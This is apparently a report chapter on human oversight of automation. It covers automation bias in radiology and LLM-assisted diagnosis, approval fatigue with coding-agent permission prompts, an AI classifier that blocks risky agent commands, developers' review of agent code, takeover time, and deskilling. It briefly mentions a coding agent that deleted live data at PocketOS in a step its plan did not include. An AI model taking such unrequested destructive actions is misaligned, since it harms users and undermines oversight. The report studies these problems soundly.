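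*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the term "automation bias" to aviation research. In the classic experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others worked without one.

People with the computer made two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, they missed an event because the computer had not pointed it out. In a *commission error*, they did what the computer recommended even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People with the computer did worse on the monitoring task than people without one. Avoiding a commission error requires weighing the computer's advice against other evidence, while avoiding an omission error requires looking for a problem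 when nothing has suggested there is one.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how large commission errors could be among specialists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

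| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain these results. But how readily a reviewer accepts a suggestion depends on how reliable the machine seems, and the radiologists had just seen it get ten out of ten cases right. Experience made them less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong.

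The experiment did not involve a real AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that it therefore measures how people respond to advice they attribute to an AI, and that its figures do not apply directly to hospital practice. All the radiologists received suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment also can't show how they would have rated the same images without them.

### Doctors with wrong AI advice in 2025 and 2026

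Later trials used real AI systems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

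Doctors given recommendations with errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors' training evidently did not protect them fully, and how much it helped is unknown because the trial included no untrained doctors.

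The study also had no group without AI, so some doctors may have made the mistakes that the researchers put into the advice even if they had never seen it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could check for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in some the doctor could not see its suggestions.

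When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases if the doctor could see the suggestion and in 39% if not. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened without the suggestion, because a misleading case can lead the doctor and the machine to the same wrong diagnosis. The 17-point difference may be due to automation bias or chance (*p* = 0.09). Counting only how often doctors agree with wrong advice will overstate the effect of the advice.

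The assistant also did more good than harm. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62% of those without. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker. Still, a hospital that removed such an assistant to prevent automation bias might end up with more wrong diagnoses.

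### When the machine leaves something out

A mammography study gives the clearest recent evidence on omission errors. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases with the AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

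In another 14 cases, the AI marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, yet readers made fewer mistakes with it than on their own. The median share of these women whom they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images led six of the ten readers to mark a false alarm on their own. The AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers marked a false alarm when using it. Perhaps the low scores reassured the others.

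The researchers conclude that makers of such systems should concentrate on missing fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. A reader can examine a false mark and reject it, but the system gives no prompt to examine a cancer it failed to mark.

But the readers may simply have become less ready to call anything cancer when using the AI, which would also explain why they saw less to worry about in both groups of cases. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so practice or memory may have contributed. The readers may also have behaved differently than at work, because two-thirds of the test cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

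Language models leave things out too. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. When asked to report every significant finding, four models mentioned the urgent problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model. Some of these models are now old. Every sentence of the work-up may be correct, in which case a doctor who checks only what it says will find no error.

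### Do people trust machines too much, or advice in general?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that separated the effects of right and wrong AI advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. People also agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

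Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors did about 40% worse on chest X-rays with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague.

In real screening, radiologists may even trust an AI too little. A trial in Sweden used an AI system on the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the trial's researchers found that radiologists treated a warning from the AI differently from one by a fellow radiologist. As a result, they may have called back too few of the women the AI flagged. This is a mild form of Woods's other way out of the bind, in which people reject the machine's answer because it comes from a machine.

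These findings are compatible if whether a reviewer accepts an answer depends on how reliable they think the source is. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, people had just seen ten correct suggestions. A radiologist in a screening programme may instead have seen the AI flag many healthy women. Neither experience helps a reviewer tell which particular answer is wrong.

### Models that guess

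A person who doesn't know an answer often hesitates or says so, and a reviewer can then check the doubtful answers more carefully. AI models differ widely in whether they do the same, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined.

This guessing rate covers only the questions a model can't answer, so it differs from the overall error rate. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 60% of the other ten. It gives six wrong answers and declines four questions. The user receives 96 answers, and the six wrong ones may read just as well as the rest. A model that guesses on only 10% of those ten questions would give one wrong answer.

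Fluent writing may make people more likely to accept a machine's wrong answer by suggesting more confidence than is warranted. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Approving an agent's commands

An AI agent that asks permission before it acts can require its user to review actions dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

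Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people supervise an agent while also using it to get something done. To approve a step properly, users have to judge it as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee side effects.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, but a 97% approval rate does not establish this. If only 0.2% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all commands. Finding out whether users check commands requires showing them one they should reject.

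In a study that a research company ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task with an AI agent. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the later group may also include more people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

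The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They were working in a test environment, where a deletion would not have harmed them, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to indicate a good safeguard.

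The automated check is a separate AI model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught 137 of those 937 (15%) but only 6 of the 116 that the model let through (5%). Having a person approve every command as well would therefore have added very little. Woods had warned that a user who repeats the machine's work adds redundancy when the system may need diversity, meaning a second check that fails in different cases.

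Users approve almost every command Claude Code asks to run, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's own goals, and users see far fewer plans than permission prompts. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out. So the same people can be demanding reviewers when they have grounds for an opinion and can ask for something different.

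### What developers check instead of the code

Developers usually review an agent's finished work as well as its individual actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they do this. Most were experienced and used agents daily. The agents produced a lot of code, which was harder to understand than code the developers had written themselves. When developers asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts too.

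Many had found shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan closely and assumed that the agent had followed it. That saves a lot of reading, but the plan won't include any step the agent added along the way, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Others relied on tests. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would never need to read the code. That works only if the tests cover everything that matters, and the agent often writes the tests too.

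Skimming was also common. One developer skimmed the function names and the agent's summary before sharing any code. This can reveal a function that doesn't belong, but it is unlikely to reveal that one is missing. Developers also tended to trust the agent with unfamiliar work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". In signal detection terms, this developer was paying full attention but probably had low sensitivity. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

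Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their sample was small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Several were strict with code that would join a larger system and relaxed about prototypes, which makes sense because the consequences of an error differ so much.

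*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is more reassuring. The researchers observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers planned the work, actively supervised the agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They did not always read the code, but they kept agents away from complex tasks and core business rules, which was one way to avoid having to catch difficult errors. At least one company's developers now give agents most of their work. If other developers do too, this precaution has become less common.

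### Twice the output and no more reversions

If people accept more wrong answers as they use more AI, their work should eventually suffer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the shared code.

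Human review did not keep up as pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |

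The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of attention to give and approved the extra pull requests with little scrutiny.

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After a change by AI was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

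Reversions did not rise, which is good evidence that AI was not adding many errors of the kind users notice quickly. A change that stops customers from logging in, for example, will cause complaints within hours, whether or not anyone reviewed it. The result also suggests that most of the silently approved changes deserved approval. Reviewers at this company did not automatically approve AI's work, either. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those by AI received about 9% more human comments than the others.

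*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of companies, using public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with detectable AI use, and 46% as many on changes without it. Some changes in the second group may have involved AI that left no trace. But if attention fell almost as much for code that people wrote, the volume of work is probably a better explanation than excessive trust in AI.

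Reversions are much weaker evidence about errors that cause no obvious failure. The share of changes that a team reverses is the product of three numbers: the share that are wrong, the share of wrong changes that somebody notices, and the share of those that the team undoes instead of repairing. Suppose 2% of changes are wrong, people notice half of the errors, and they reverse half of what they notice. The team then reverses 0.5% of its changes. If the share of wrong changes doubles to 4% but people notice only a quarter of the errors, the team still reverses 0.5%. People were reviewing less of the code, so they may have noticed a smaller share of the errors.

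Teams may also repair errors without reversing anything. Bug fixes per developer at the company grew by a factor of 2.6, while all pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes were for new code or for old faults that developers finally had time to fix. Their measures also do not capture service failures or code that has become harder to maintain.

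AI's share of the work rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so errors that are slow to surface had less than six months to appear in much of that code. When someone does notice an error like the misread rule for late fees, a developer will probably correct it in a new pull request, which will not change the reversion count.

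## Taking over when the automation stops

When an autopilot disconnects or a plant's control system reaches its limits, the operator may have only minutes or seconds to take over a running process. By contrast, a developer who approves a faulty change can often repair it days later.

### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge's 1983 explanation of why taking over is so hard starts with the designer. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. These usually include checking that the automation works and, when it doesn't, either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

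People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

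If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging this either.

The automation usually hands over control when something is already wrong. The process then needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. But the operator may be out of practice at controlling by hand, and so has to make extra adjustments to correct their own clumsy ones. When the process responds oddly, they can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or their last adjustment. Calling a supervisor may not help, since the supervisor has not been controlling the process either.

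Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She connected this with the value people place on being skilled, including knowing that they could take over if they had to.

### A picture that takes time to build

Someone who controls a process by hand remembers the latest readings, along with what they have predicted, what they have decided and what they mean to do next. For example, a boiler operator may know that the pressure has been rising since they increased the fuel, expect it to level off within five minutes, and plan to cut the fuel if it doesn't. A person who has just sat down at the panel can see the pressure but doesn't have this history, prediction or plan.

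This working picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this, and has to act on very little information until there is time to check and think.

Researchers describe such an operator as *out of the loop*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. They compared five arrangements:

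- The person decided without help.
- The system made suggestions.
- The system acted if the person agreed.
- The system acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system acted alone.

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Participants using automation could still report the facts in front of them, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. The researchers considered several causes, including poor vigilance and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from working out an answer to passively receiving it.

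This complicates Norman's argument that poor feedback causes the trouble. If passive processing is the cause, an operator can look at a good display and still be slow to take over. However, the experiment measured decisions in a laboratory task, and slower decisions are not always worse.

A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), gave a more mixed result. Having the system carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but it made people worse at recovering from failures. When the system chose the action, people had higher situation awareness. So automation does not always lower awareness, and researchers still dispute how much of a task can be safely automated.

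### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. A few minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The resulting danger was a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

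In the table, the *steering bars* are lines on the main display that show a pilot which way to point the aircraft.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What the automation withdrew or changed | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the flight computers drop their protection against stalling. Automatic thrust follows within seconds | An alarm for the disconnection, and the aircraft rolling to the right | The pilot flying says "I have the controls", steers left and pulls the nose up |
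| 3–11 | The steering bars disappear | The left speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60. A stall warning sounds twice, for a second or less | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 | | A series of messages, none of which identifies the speed problem | The other pilot reads them out in a disorganised way. The nose has risen to 11 degrees |
| 21–31 | The steering bars return, now set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute | The instruments show a climb | The other pilot asks several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough |
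| 31 | | The left speed display is right again, at 223 knots | The aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 | | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. Neither pilot mentions the warning |
| About 61 | | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | The pilot flying keeps pulling up, and the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
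| 97 | The stall warning soon stops, because the computers reject the readings it depends on | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| About 132 | The readings become valid again | The stall warning restarts | The pilot flying has just lowered the nose |
| 263 | | | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying took the controls almost at once, so slow reactions did not cause the accident. The crew recognised within 11 seconds that the speeds were wrong, but they never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known nose angle and thrust and stop relying on the speed display. They had practised that procedure in a simulator some months before, in a scenario without the many messages they faced in the accident.

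The BEA simulated what would have happened if the pilot flying had left the controls alone. The aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. The right response was therefore to level the wings gently and do little else, but that is hard to recognize when an alarm has just sounded and you don't know what has failed.

The automation made taking over harder. The flight computers' check for several blocked probes worked, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the loss of protection. A separate altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. When the steering bars reappeared, they may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up. Later, lowering the nose made the readings valid again, which restarted the stall warning and could make the right action seem wrong.

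The captain's position comes closest to Bainbridge's description. He came back after 97 seconds to an aircraft at about the altitude where he had left it, and the copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. He needed to know the sequence of events to diagnose the problem, but he had no time to ask.

Other crews had coped with the same failure. BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Apart from five deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the procedure for it.

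These flights fit Hollnagel and Dekker's argument that people's ability to depart from a plan keeps systems working. But the crew of Air France 447 also departed from the procedure, so improvisation alone does not explain why the others survived. The more useful difference is that the other crews kept the aircraft roughly where it was, which gave them time even when they had misunderstood the fault. The 13 safe outcomes suggest that the crash was an unusual result of such a takeover, but they do not show that it is safe, and BEA could study only cases with adequate records.

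### How quickly drivers take over

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for different test conditions ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them by sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

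Takeover time normally measures how long the driver takes to first steer or brake, even if that is the wrong response. By this measure, the pilot flying Air France 447 responded quickly, but his inputs were wrong. The practice effect also matters, because a driver whose automation first fails after two years of trouble-free use has had no recent practice at taking over.

### Does supervising dull attention?

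A common explanation for slow takeovers is that supervising a machine demands so little of people that they stop paying attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, which combined 41 studies with a total of 1,482 participants. The studies all compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road.

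Mental workload, meaning how much of a person's mental capacity the task takes up, did not differ significantly. The estimated difference was 0.04, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.15, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

The result depended somewhat on how researchers measured workload. Heart rate, brain activity and other bodily measures showed no difference between manual and automated driving. Tests of how fast drivers responded to a signal suggested slightly more workload with automation, although drivers can also respond slowly because they have too little to do. Drivers rated manual driving as more demanding than automated driving only when they also had a second task.

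With automation on, drivers looked at the road less and at other things more, a medium-sized effect of 0.51. They also did more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone, but that result came mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators. The studies on real roads showed no significant difference, perhaps because an experimenter was often in the car.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to relieve boredom, which brings their workload back to a comfortable level. That would explain why workload stays the same while drivers look around, but the studies did not test this directly. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies with small effects on workload had gone unpublished, which makes a large undetected difference in workload even less likely.

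Supervision therefore does not always dull attention. A supervising driver can be as mentally busy as one who is steering, yet still be attending to the wrong thing. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned displays on which very little happens, unlike a road with traffic. Her paper also cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think.

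Average workload may also hide changes that come with time and experience. In one of the 41 studies, glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of a 40-minute drive with automation, but not in manual driving. In two others, only drivers who had used partial automation before did more unrelated tasks while using it. An employer who tests new operators for an hour could miss both effects.

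### The operator's calculation

The sum that tells a nurse whether there is time to replace a failed pump applies to any takeover. Let *n* be the time to notice the failure, *u* the time to understand it well enough to choose an action, and *a* the time to start that action. Let *h* be the time from the start of the failure to the last moment at which the action would still prevent the harm. A takeover is safe only if

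*n* + *u* + *a* < *h*.

Takeover time is measured from the failure, even if the alarm comes later or never sounds. On the *Royal Majesty*, it was more than 33 hours.

For example, a partially automated car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, might fail to react to a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead and give no warning. If the driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. The driver must start braking within the first 94 metres, so *h* is 3.1 seconds.

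A driver who is watching the road might notice the lorry in half a second, take one second to realise that the car is not slowing, and need another half-second to reach the brake. That takes two seconds in total, and the car stops with 34 metres to spare. If the driver has just begun a two-second glance away from the road, noticing takes two seconds and the total becomes 3.5 seconds. The car then hits the lorry at about 48 kilometres an hour, even though both drivers may have had the same mental workload.

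The table compares this case with a loss of airspeed readings in cruise and with an AI agent. The times for the driver and the programmer are illustrative. The times for the aircraft come from the Air France 447 timeline, except for an assumed five seconds to set the nose angle and thrust.

| Situation | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, driver watching the road | 0.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2 s | 3.1 s |
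| Car, driver looking away | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Aircraft in cruise, speeds lost | 1 s | 10 s | 5 s | 16 s | 46 s until the continuous stall warning |
| Agent deleting live data, programmer watching | 5 s | 15 s | 2 s | 22 s | 9 s at most |
| Agent editing a separate copy overnight | 8 h | 1 h | 1 min | About 9 h | Until somebody releases the changes |

The crew of Air France 447 had time to spare on paper, but they noticed a symptom, the lost speeds, and never reached the right action, so *u* never ended. Their first actions also shortened *h*. If the pilot flying had held the nose steady, the aircraft would not have approached a stall 46 seconds later. An operator who doesn't yet understand a failure should therefore start with whatever keeps the process stable, provided they have worked out beforehand what that is.

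For the agent, the value in the last column depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do. The nine-second figure comes from the PocketOS deletion. It can overstate the time a programmer has to intervene, because the programmer may be unable to cancel a command once the agent has sent it.

Watching an agent closely may not keep *n* short either. Suppose the agent runs a command every five seconds and the programmer needs 20 seconds to read and judge each one. After ten minutes of constant attention, the programmer has read 30 of the 120 commands the agent has run. With 90 left to read, the programmer will reach the latest command about 30 minutes after it ran.

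To be safe, the calculation should use a time that nearly all operators can meet, rather than the average. In the example, a driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds would just meet the 3.1-second limit, but many drivers are slower. Operators should be tested without warning, in the conditions in which the failure is likely to happen.

### When the sum does not fit

If operators need too long to take over, telling them to be more careful will rarely shorten that time enough. Which remedy works depends on how much time is available and whether the process can stop.

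Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends that the machine do it automatically. A coding agent can usually stop and wait for a person before any command that deletes data, sends a message or changes a live system. Waiting takes some time, but it lets the person understand the situation before the agent acts. To avoid approval fatigue, the agent should stop rarely and only for steps that nobody can reverse.

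A process can keep running after its automation stops. When the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected, the aircraft went on flying and somebody had to control it. A driver is in the same position when a car hands back control on a motorway. For processes like these, the designer has to provide a state in which the process can safely wait, and automation that can reach that state without the operator. A car, for example, could slow down and pull over by itself.

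Bainbridge sorts processes that cannot simply stop by how fast they fail:

- If the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can take over by hand.
- If there is less time, the operator may be able to "buy time" with a response practised until it is automatic. This requires frequent work on a realistic simulator, and enough knowledge of possible failures to be sure that the response suits all of them.
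- If the response involves more actions than a person can make in the time, the machine should make some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.
- If the failure takes only seconds, the machine needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

The car in the example belongs in the last group whenever its driver might look away, so it needs automatic emergency braking that does not depend on the system that failed. The loss of airspeed readings belongs in the second group, because crews can practise holding a known nose angle and thrust, and doing so is safe even before they know which probes have failed.

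Automatic shutdown has its own risks. A car that stops in a lane of moving traffic may cause a collision, and an agent that halts halfway through reorganising a database may leave it unusable. False alarms will also stop work that was going well, and operators who lose enough time to them will look for a way to switch the shutdown off. Before relying on automatic shutdown, operators should know what state it leaves the system in and how to restart from there.

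Designers can often shorten the times in the sum instead. An alarm that sounds when the automation is working unusually hard, before it reaches its limit, shortens *n*. A message that names the cause shortens *u*. The flight computers on Air France 447 had enough information to determine that the speed measurements were unreliable, but did not display this to the crew. A single control that stops everything shortens *a*.

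The operator can also lengthen *h*, often more easily. At 80 kilometres an hour, the car in the example would need about 31 metres to stop, and the driver would have 5.4 seconds before having to brake, which is enough for the two-second glance. If a hosting company keeps deleted databases for a week, a programmer has a week to notice a mistaken deletion. In a planned handover, the person taking over can arrive 15 minutes early, as the old process operators did.

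## How skill is lost when the machine does the work

An operator may have enough time to take over and still fail, because they can no longer do the job. Bainbridge warned that skills fade when people stop using them. Researchers have since tested which skills fade and how fast, first with pilots and more recently with doctors, programmers and school students.

*Deskilling* happens when a person loses an ability because a machine now does the work. People who are still learning can instead experience *never-skilling*, in which they never acquire the ability because they always have the machine, or *mis-skilling*, in which they acquire a faulty version of it.

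Ordinary work maintains a skill through practice, recall, and feedback when something goes wrong. An expert who hands a task to a machine loses the practice and the recall. For example, a pilot no longer has to remember the next leg of the route if the computer switches to it automatically. A beginner who asks a machine for the answer before attempting a problem recalls nothing and makes no errors to learn from. Mis-skilling happens when the feedback rewards the wrong thing. If a teacher praises a trainee for finding every spot that an AI has marked, the trainee gets better at finding marks, which won't help them find a tumour the AI has missed.

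### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The trainees scanned the instruments and handled the controls nearly as well as before, but they were worse at remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position.

Airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this has a similar effect. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different automatic systems turned off.

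The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. When arriving at an airport without the aids, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments, off speed on seven and off altitude on five. With the autopilot on, they did so on zero, four and one, and the differences could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart. All had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it.

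| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no errors in the exercise. Nearly all could still work the beacon equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

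The researchers also gave the pilots the fault that began the Air France 447 accident, a blockage in the system that measures airspeed. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and for half of them it went off at least four times. Pilots who said their airlines had them practise handling puzzling instrument readings did no better. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

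About every two minutes, the pilots reported what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Following the computer's work closely may therefore help to preserve the skill, although inattentive pilots may have been weaker navigators all along. The study tested each pilot only once, so it inferred the loss of skill from their earlier training instead of measuring it directly.

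Finer tests show that manual flying skill can decline too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours but had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the deviation allowed in a licensing test. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so differences in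 recent practice may not explain the whole gap.

These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot can stay within that limit and still fly less precisely than before.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for cancers and adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Clinics now use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

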